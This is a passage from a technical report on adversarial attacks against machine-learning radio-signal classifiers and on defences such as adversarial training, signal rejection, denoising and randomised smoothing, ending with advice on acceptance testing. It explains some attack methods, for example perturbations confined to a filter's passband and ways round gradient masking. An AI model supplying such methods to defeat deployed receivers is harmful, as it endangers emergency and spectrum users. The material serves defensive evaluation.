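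Police, fire and ambulance crews are more exposed because they also send video, maps and patient data. Many countries give them priority on commercial networks or are moving them onto such networks, and the FCC's advisory council has warned about this dependence. Priority helps when a working cell is congested, but it cannot repair a link when a jammer damages most of the blocks. If an attack kept the base station from responding to the jammer, even a high-priority user might lose the connection or have to repeat messages.

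In many countries, a phone that loses its own network can place an emergency call on any other network within reach, and a jammer that covers one operator's frequencies may leave another's untouched. This fallback works best when a cell disappears completely. A badly degraded cell may keep transmitting, and the phone may stay connected to it while the call repeatedly fails. A classifier error that leaves a cell barely working could therefore be worse for an emergency caller than one that shuts it down.

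Learned positioning creates a different risk because emergency services may depend on a phone's estimated location when the caller can't say where they are. Phones usually combine satellite navigation with nearby Wi-Fi and cellular signals, which limits the effect of one bad source, but the satellite signal is often weak indoors. An attack that moved the estimate to the next street could delay an ambulance even if the call went through. The O-RAN experiments did not test positioning, so their results can't be used to estimate how likely such an error is.

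## Defences and how to tell whether they work

Engineers can make a radio classifier harder to fool by training it on adversarial samples, rejecting suspicious signals, cleaning each signal first, or averaging the labels of many noisy copies of the signal. They can also add safeguards around the classifier so that a wrong label does less harm. Nearly every published defence improves accuracy in its own tests, but some of those tests used attacks that were not designed to get around the defence.

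### Attacks that take the defence into account

A filter placed in front of a classifier may stop most perturbations computed for the classifier alone, but this result can overstate how well the filter works. In Wen and colleagues' eavesdropping simulations, a filter considerably weakened established attacks but had little effect on a perturbation confined to the frequencies it lets through.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls an attack adaptive if the attacker designs it after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works. Only the threat model restricts such an attacker, and in radio that means a power limit and some assumptions about access. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) considers tests with non-adaptive attacks necessary but of very limited use. Even the best existing attacks may do badly against a new defence, because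 their inventors tuned them against older ones.

Gradient masking is a common problem that makes a defence look stronger than it is. The defence disrupts the gradients that FGSM and PGD follow, but harmful perturbations still exist. For example, a defence might round every I/Q value to a coarse grid. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the computed gradient is zero and FGSM has no direction to follow. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when computing the gradients, or use a surrogate model that doesn't round.

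Testers can also understate the danger by running several attacks and reporting a separate average for each. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on the first 50 of 100 signals and another fools it on the other 50. The classifier is 50 per cent accurate against each attack, but an attacker who can choose between them for each signal fools it every time. *Obfuscated Gradients* therefore recommends scoring each input by the most damaging attack on it.

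### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss on the training signals. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest loss after an attacker has made each signal as hard as possible:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y, θ) ]

θ stands for the weights, x for a training signal, y for its correct label and δ for the perturbation, whose size is at most ε. E is the average over all training signals. The software alternates between the two parts. It first holds the weights fixed and uses FGSM or PGD to find perturbations that raise the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered signals. Because the weights have changed, it must compute new perturbations for the next batch. Many versions also train on the unaltered signals to keep the network accurate on them.

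The main drawback of adversarial training is the extra computing time. Ten-step PGD adds ten gradient calculations to each training step, so training takes roughly eleven times as long. The network may also lose accuracy on clean signals, and it may resist only the kind of attack it was trained on.

In *Adversarial Attack and Defense for LoRa Device Identification and Authentication*, Sagduyu and Erpek (2024) tested adversarial training on outdoor recordings of two LoRa transmitters, made at a distance of five metres. They attacked a convolutional network that told the two devices apart, using FGSM perturbations with half the signal's power (a PSR of −3 dB). The attack succeeded 98.7 per cent of the time before adversarial training and 0.29 per cent of the time afterwards. The adversarially trained network was 96.0 per cent accurate on clean signals.

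These two results are hard to reconcile. The network's 96.0 per cent accuracy means that it mislabelled 4 per cent of clean signals, so it made fewer mistakes under attack than without one. The likely explanation is that FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation. The perturbation can then carry a trace of that label, which the network may learn to use. Sagduyu and Erpek trained and tested with the same one-step attack, and they acknowledge that the defence might not work against other attacks.

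In *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024) retrained a modulation classifier for RML2016.10A on FGSM samples of a single strength to test how it handled attacks that differed from its training. Retraining helped against perturbations with as little as a fifth of that amplitude, but against much weaker ones the retrained network could do worse than the original.

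As a remedy, the researchers trained several classifiers, each for one perturbation strength, and added a network that estimates the strength of the incoming perturbation and selects a classifier. The estimator picked the correct one of four strength levels 72 per cent of the time. With the strongest perturbations, at a PSR of roughly −2 dB, accuracy at high SNR rose from about 10 to about 60 per cent. Against DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, accuracy improved by only 8 per cent. Retraining the system on DeepFool samples brought it to 57 per cent.

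According to the abstract, the attacker has perfect knowledge of the defender, but in the description of the defence the attacker copies the network as it was before retraining. An adaptive attacker would copy the finished system and could also try to make the estimator select the wrong classifier.

### Robust networks for small devices

Adversarial training works less well on small networks, which is a problem for battery-powered sensors. *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2025) compared two adversarially trained transformers, networks that divide a signal into short stretches and calculate how much weight each stretch should give to the others. Under PGD at a PSR of −20 dB, the transformer with about 802,000 parameters was 63.1 per cent accurate, while the one with about 231,000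 was 50.8 per cent accurate.

Distillation, which trains the small transformer to imitate the large one, nearly closed the gap. During training, both networks received the same adversarial samples, and the small network's loss included a penalty for differences between its attention map (the table of weights between stretches of the signal) and the large network's. This raised the small network's accuracy under PGD to about 63 per cent, almost the same as the large network's, compared with about 37 per cent for an undefended transformer.

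The test was reasonably fair because the attacker had full knowledge of the defended network, and there was no separate filter or detector to get around. A wider range of attacks could still reveal more errors. The researchers also computed perturbations on a surrogate with about 103,000 parameters. Against these, the defended network was 80.0 per cent accurate at −20 dB, about 17 percentage points better than the undefended one. They ran everything on a desktop graphics processor, so the results do not show how much energy the small network would use in a sensor. The work was posted in 2025 but had already appeared in a journal in 2023.

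### Rejecting suspicious signals

A classifier can decline to label a signal that looks unusual. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024), in *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, describe such a method, called neural rejection, which first appeared in a journal in 2021 and became a standard point of comparison. It was not quite the first defence for modulation classification, although they present it as such. Kim and colleagues had already tested a defence based on added noise, and their references include work from 2019 on detecting adversarial samples and reducing their effect.

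Neural rejection exploits the fact that the effect of an adversarial perturbation grows as the signal passes through the network's layers, while random noise of the same power has a much smaller effect by the last layer. The system passes the last layer's output to a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, which scores how closely the signal resembles known examples of each modulation. The system rejects the signal if every score is below a threshold.

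To keep the network from becoming overconfident, the researchers also added random noise to the signals during training and lowered the target score for the correct modulation from 1 to about 0.91, dividing the remainder among the other ten modulations. The results below are for test signals with an SNR of 10 dB and count a rejected adversarial sample as a success.

| Modulation | Undefended, −20 dB PSR | With rejection, −20 dB PSR | Undefended, −10 dB PSR | With rejection, −10 dB PSR |
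|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPSK | 1.9% | 31.0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| 8PSK | 1.2% | 54.4% | 0% | 5.9% |
| BPSK | 64.4% | 65.5% | 0.2% | 7.0% |
| 64QAM | 12.7% | 59.1% | 0.4% | 34.4% |
| Single-sideband AM | 16.5% | 98.5% | 0.1% | 59.2% |

The system also rejects some good signals. The researchers set the threshold to reject 10 per cent of the clean signals it would otherwise have classified correctly. At ten labels a second, a sensor would reject about 86,000 such signals a day without any attack. Rejection is also a success for only some users. An eavesdropper avoids decoding a signal with the wrong demodulator, but a spectrum-sharing system still has to decide whether to open the channel.

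The attacker in these tests knew the threshold and computed the perturbation through both parts of the system, but took only one step. In later work by the same group, PGD, which takes several steps, was much more damaging. At a PSR of −10 dB, nearly all PGD attacks got past neural rejection.

That later work, *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* by Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, builds the detector into a transformer. The network processes segments of the signal along with an extra set of learned numbers, the indicator token, which gathers information from every segment. The token's final value determines whether the system labels the signal clean or attacked. The network trains on both clean and attacked signals, and detection gets 90 per cent of the weight in the loss.

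The researchers designed their attacks to fool both the detector and the classifier, which makes this one of the better adaptive tests in the field. The system detected 80 per cent of PGD attacks at a PSR of −20 dB and 68 per cent at −10 dB. The attacks weighted the two goals equally, and a more determined attacker could try other weightings. On a desktop graphics processor, the system handled 1,000 signals in 0.21 seconds, compared with 2.43 seconds for neural rejection.

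The paper reports the share of attacks missed and the overall accuracy on equal numbers of clean and attacked signals, but does not report the false-alarm rate separately. That rate matters a great deal because attacks would probably be rare in service. Suppose one signal in a thousand is under attack, and the detector catches 80 per cent of attacks but flags 5 per cent of clean signals. Out of a million signals, it would raise about 800 correct alarms and 50,000 false ones, and operators might soon ignore the alarms. A detector can also fail on unfamiliar equipment, as the satellite detector did with a new type of radio.

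### Cleaning the signal first

The simplest way to clean a signal is to filter it. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*, found that most signals in RML2016.10A concentrate their power at low frequencies, whereas FGSM and PGD perturbations spread it more widely. A low-pass filter reduced QPSK signals by 1.6 dB and their perturbations by 3.4 dB. But it reduced single-sideband AM signals by 9.8 dB and their perturbations by only 3.0 dB, which made those signals easier to attack. Combined with random noise, the filter raised average accuracy under attack by 18 to 19 per cent. The paper describes no attack designed to pass through the filter, although Wen and colleagues defeated their own filter with such an attack.

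Other methods are meant to repair the signal. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) uses Shapley values, which divide a result among the inputs that contributed to it, to measure the damage an attack does. A denoising autoencoder is meant to remove the perturbation by compressing the signal into a few numbers and rebuilding it. When Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler retested this method, accuracy at high SNR was about 50 per cent at a PSR of roughly −16 dB but fell to nearly 10 per cent as the perturbation grew. Earlier studies had reported better results, but with weak perturbations.

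A defence that averages the outputs of six networks, half of them trained on I/Q samples and half on the signals' frequency content, was nearly 50 per cent accurate when retested at the same −16 dB. The original study had impressive results with four modulations, while the retest used 11, including two kinds of AM. A defence that does well on an easy dataset may therefore do much worse on a harder one.

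In 2026, Liu and colleagues published a denoising defence that trains only on clean signals. The training software mixes each signal x with random noise e:

x_t = t·x + (1 − t)·e

The mixture ranges from all noise at t = 0 to all signal at t = 1. The denoising network learns to recover x. In use, the operator chooses a value of t and runs the network on the received signal as if it were a mixture with that value, without adding any noise. The classifier then labels the output. A low t removes more of the perturbation but also damages the signal.

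The researchers tested the method on the 24 modulations in RML2018.01A, using only signals with an SNR of 10 dB. PGD could change each input number by up to 0.1 in its weakest version and up to 0.2 in its strongest. The paper does not convert these limits to a PSR.

| Chosen t | Accuracy on clean signals | Under weakest PGD | Under strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 37.7% | 39.0% | 36.7% |
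| 0.80 | 53.5% | 45.0% | 38.6% |
| 0.85 | 70.0% | 42.3% | 37.1% |
| 0.90 | 80.4% | 37.9% | 34.1% |

Liu and colleagues chose 0.85 as a compromise. Compared with a network adversarially trained on PGD samples, they report a relative improvement in accuracy of at least 20.58 per cent under PGD and 10.20 per cent on clean signals. Their system's accuracy under PGD was 37.1 to 42.3 per cent, so the minimum gain amounts to six or seven percentage points, and the system still mislabelled more than half of the attacked signals. On clean signals, accuracy rose from about 63.5 to 70.0 per cent.

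The method takes 1.21 hours to train on a graphics processor, compared with 14.68 for adversarial training. However, the receiver has to run a second network on every signal, and the paper gives no figure for the added delay. The results also cover only one SNR, so they don't show how well the method would work on weak signals, where the denoiser would also have to remove natural noise.

More seriously, the paper describes no attack computed through the denoiser. Two of its results suggest that the attacks were computed for the classifier alone rather than for the combined system they had to fool. AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that normally does at least as much damage as PGD, left accuracy at 46.7 per cent, whereas PGD with the same limit left it at 42.3 per cent. The most damaging attack was MIM, which is designed to produce perturbations that also work on other networks. It reduced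 accuracy to between 22.8 and 34.6 per cent. An attacker with copies of both networks could compute gradients through the two together. Until someone tries this, the claimed advantage over adversarial training remains uncertain.

### What a certificate guarantees

Randomised smoothing can offer a guarantee against every attack up to a certain strength, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The software makes many copies of a signal, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains the intuition: a small shift in the input can change the label of one noisy copy, but it can't change the distribution of the copies much. The label is certain to stay the same for any perturbation smaller than

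R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is a cautious estimate of the share of copies that receive the winning label. The function Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for 50 per cent, 1.28 for 90 per cent and 3.09 for 99.9 per cent. The size of a perturbation here is the square root of the sum of its squared values.

For a signal of n numbers, the noise has a total power of about nσ², while the largest perturbation covered by the guarantee has a power of R². The ratio of the two is

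(Φ⁻¹(p))² / n

Suppose a signal has 256 numbers, the operator adds noise 10 dB weaker than the signal, and all 10,000 copies receive the same label. At 99.9 per cent confidence, p is then at least 0.9993 and Φ⁻¹(p) is 3.2, which gives a ratio of 0.04, or −14 dB. The certificate therefore covers every perturbation up to a PSR of −24 dB. If p is only 0.9, it covers perturbations up to about −32 dB. For a signal of 2,048 numbers, the limit is only −33 dB even if all the copies receive the same label. The operator has to add much more noise than the adversarial perturbation it protects against, which is another result of the √n rule.

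Zhang, Zhong and colleagues applied smoothing to modulation classification, using 10,000 noisy copies of each signal and σ = 0.001. Their certified results are hard to convert into a power limit because the paper is inconsistent about the noise level. Its formula treats σ as the standard deviation, which would make the noise about 16 dB weaker than a typical signal in the dataset and let the certificate cover perturbations up to about 30 dB below the signal. The paper calls 0.001 the variance, but noise with that variance would be about 25 times as powerful as the signal. It also gives 0.01 and 0.02 as examples of certified sizes, although a standard deviation of 0.001 allows only about 0.003.

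Adding more noise extends the guarantee but makes dense modulations harder to tell apart. The repeated classification also takes a lot of computation. According to *RRISE* (2026), earlier researchers used up to 100,000 copies per image and more than 1,500 hours on graphics processors to certify 50,000 images, or nearly two minutes each. Even at the speed of the indicator-token transformer, classifying 10,000 copies of a radio signal would take about two seconds. That is acceptable for reviewing a recording but too slow for a controller that must decide within milliseconds.

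Fewer copies can still provide a useful warning. Kim and colleagues used 20 and had the classifier abstain if the vote was too close. In one example, an attacker had altered a 64QAM signal to look like 16QAM. The classifier labelled 14 copies correctly and six incorrectly, which was too close for 95 per cent confidence, so it abstained. In another, it labelled all 20 correctly. The 95 per cent refers to confidence in the outcome of the vote and does not by itself indicate how strong a perturbation the system can withstand.

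Even a proper certificate guarantees only that the label will not change, and the label may have been wrong to begin with. The certificate also doesn't restrict the attacker's power. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler consider certified methods of limited practical use in wireless systems because it is hard to set a meaningful limit on the perturbation. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) makes a similar point.

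A certificate should also specify where in the receiver it applies. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) recommends stating which version of a recording the certificate covers, how the software sets the recording's volume, and what processing follows the added noise. A certificate for features extracted from the audio does not apply to the sound wave. By the same reasoning, a guarantee for a radio signal's spectrogram would not cover the I/Q samples or the signal at the antenna.

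### Safeguards outside the network

Even the better-tested defences miss a substantial share of attacks, so the rest of the system has to limit the harm a wrong label can cause, using different safeguards for different failures.

| Safeguard | Failure it stops | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic authentication | A stranger's transmitter passes as a registered device | Jamming, stolen keys, or attacks on signals that carry no key |
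| Conventional detector in parallel | A perturbation computed for the network hides a signal | Strong jamming or a convincing fake signal |
| Several separated sensors | A perturbation designed for one receiver causes an error | An attack designed for all the channels, or altered data in a shared controller |
| Human review | A wrong label leads to a penalty or another slow decision | Harm that occurs within seconds, or errors that nobody flags |
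| Safe default | A failed or uncertain sensor exposes a protected user | A confident wrong label, or an attacker who triggers the default on purpose |

Cryptographic authentication is the strongest protection against impersonation because its security does not depend on how a neural network classifies a signal. But both the transmitter and the receiver must support it, and many old satellites and existing aircraft do not. It also can't help a sensor recognise a radar or an unlicensed station, since neither has a key to present.

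A conventional detector is useful because its limits are easier to calculate. For BPSK, the average of the squared samples is 1, and for QPSK it is 0. A perturbation whose amplitude is a fraction a of the signal's can shift this average by at most 2a + a², whatever its shape. At a PSR of −20 dB, a is 0.1 and the shift is at most 0.21, so a threshold of 0.5 still separates the two modulations. Crossing it would take a perturbation of about −13 dB. This assumes a corrected frequency offset and a window long enough for the averages to settle. The statistic distinguishes far fewer modulations than a neural network can, so it works better as a cross-check than as a replacement. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues suggest switching to a classifier of this kind when their detector raises an alarm.

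A radar sensor could clear the band whenever either a neural network or a matched filter detects radar. If an attack makes the neural network miss 90 per cent of radar signals and the matched filter independently misses 5 per cent, both miss only 4.5 per cent. This arrangement causes more false alarms, because a false detection by either detector is enough to clear the band.

Separated sensors work on a similar principle, because each receives the perturbation through a different channel. RAND's study made a broader case for combining different types of sensor. Copies of the same network at several sites still share its weaknesses, so different detection methods would give better protection. The sites also need to send their results separately, because someone who controls the software that combines the results can bypass all the sites.

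People can review a decision to fine a licensee or send an inspector, provided the station has kept the I/Q samples. They can't review ten labels a second, so the system has to select a manageable number. Selecting only low-confidence labels would miss attacks that produce confident errors. Adding a random sample of confident labels gives reviewers some chance to catch those errors, especially if the same one recurs.

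When confidence is low, the safest action depends on the system. A radar sensor can clear the band, as the CBRS rules already require when a sensor cannot determine whether a radar is active. A network that checks fingerprints can request a cryptographic key from the device. A satellite receiver can deliver the message with a warning instead of discarding it, and a monitoring station can mark the entry as unresolved. Each default has its own drawback, which an attacker may try to cause deliberately. If clearing the band would cut off emergency services, for example, the operator needs a second way to confirm the radar.

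### What an acceptance test would have to measure

Existing certification of radar sensors uses random pulses and ordinary noise, so passing it is weak evidence of resistance to a computed perturbation. A suitable test would start with the power an attacker could realistically deliver to the antenna. In open space and with similar antennas, the signal from a 10-milliwatt transmitter 500 metres away arrives only 10 dB weaker than the signal from a 10-watt transmitter 5 kilometres away. At that ratio, a PSR of −10 dB, neural rejection had lost most of its benefit for several modulations, and the indicator token missed about a third of PGD attacks. A test that stops at −30 dB would therefore need a good reason, such as a fence that keeps attackers far away.

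Engineers should test the complete system, from the receiver's input to the command it issues. They can send the signals by cable through a channel emulator, so that they know the exact power and don't interfere with anyone. In the first round, the attack team should have the network's weights, the details of any filter or detector, and the rule that turns labels into actions. A second round, in which the team has only a surrogate model and imperfect knowledge of the channel, would show how much protection secrecy and distance provide.

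Evaluators should run several attacks against each signal, count the most damaging result, and compare it with the effect of noise of the same power. They should also increase the perturbation until the system fails. If accuracy stays high even when the perturbation is stronger than the signal, the attack is probably faulty, perhaps because of gradient masking. An attack may also be faulty if its many-step version does less damage than a one-step attack of the same power.

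Whether a system passes should depend on the measurements that matter for its task, not on average accuracy. For a radar sensor, these are how often it misses a radar during an attack, how long the error lasts, and how many false alarms it raises each day with and without an attack. For a fingerprinting system, they are how often it admits an impostor and how often it locks out a genuine device. Engineers should count rejected signals separately and follow each one through to the default action to check that the fallback works.

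The number of trials limits what the test can prove. If the system withstands 300 independent attempts, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 1 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent with the same confidence takes about 3,000. These results apply only to the attacks and conditions tested, so some recordings should come from places, receivers and months from which the designers have seen no data.

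Passing an adversarial test applies only to the version of the system tested. Retraining changes the weights, and a new receiver or filter changes the input, so the operator should repeat the test after each of these updates. The attack team should also design new attacks for the updated system, because perturbations that failed against the old version show little about what would work against the new one.
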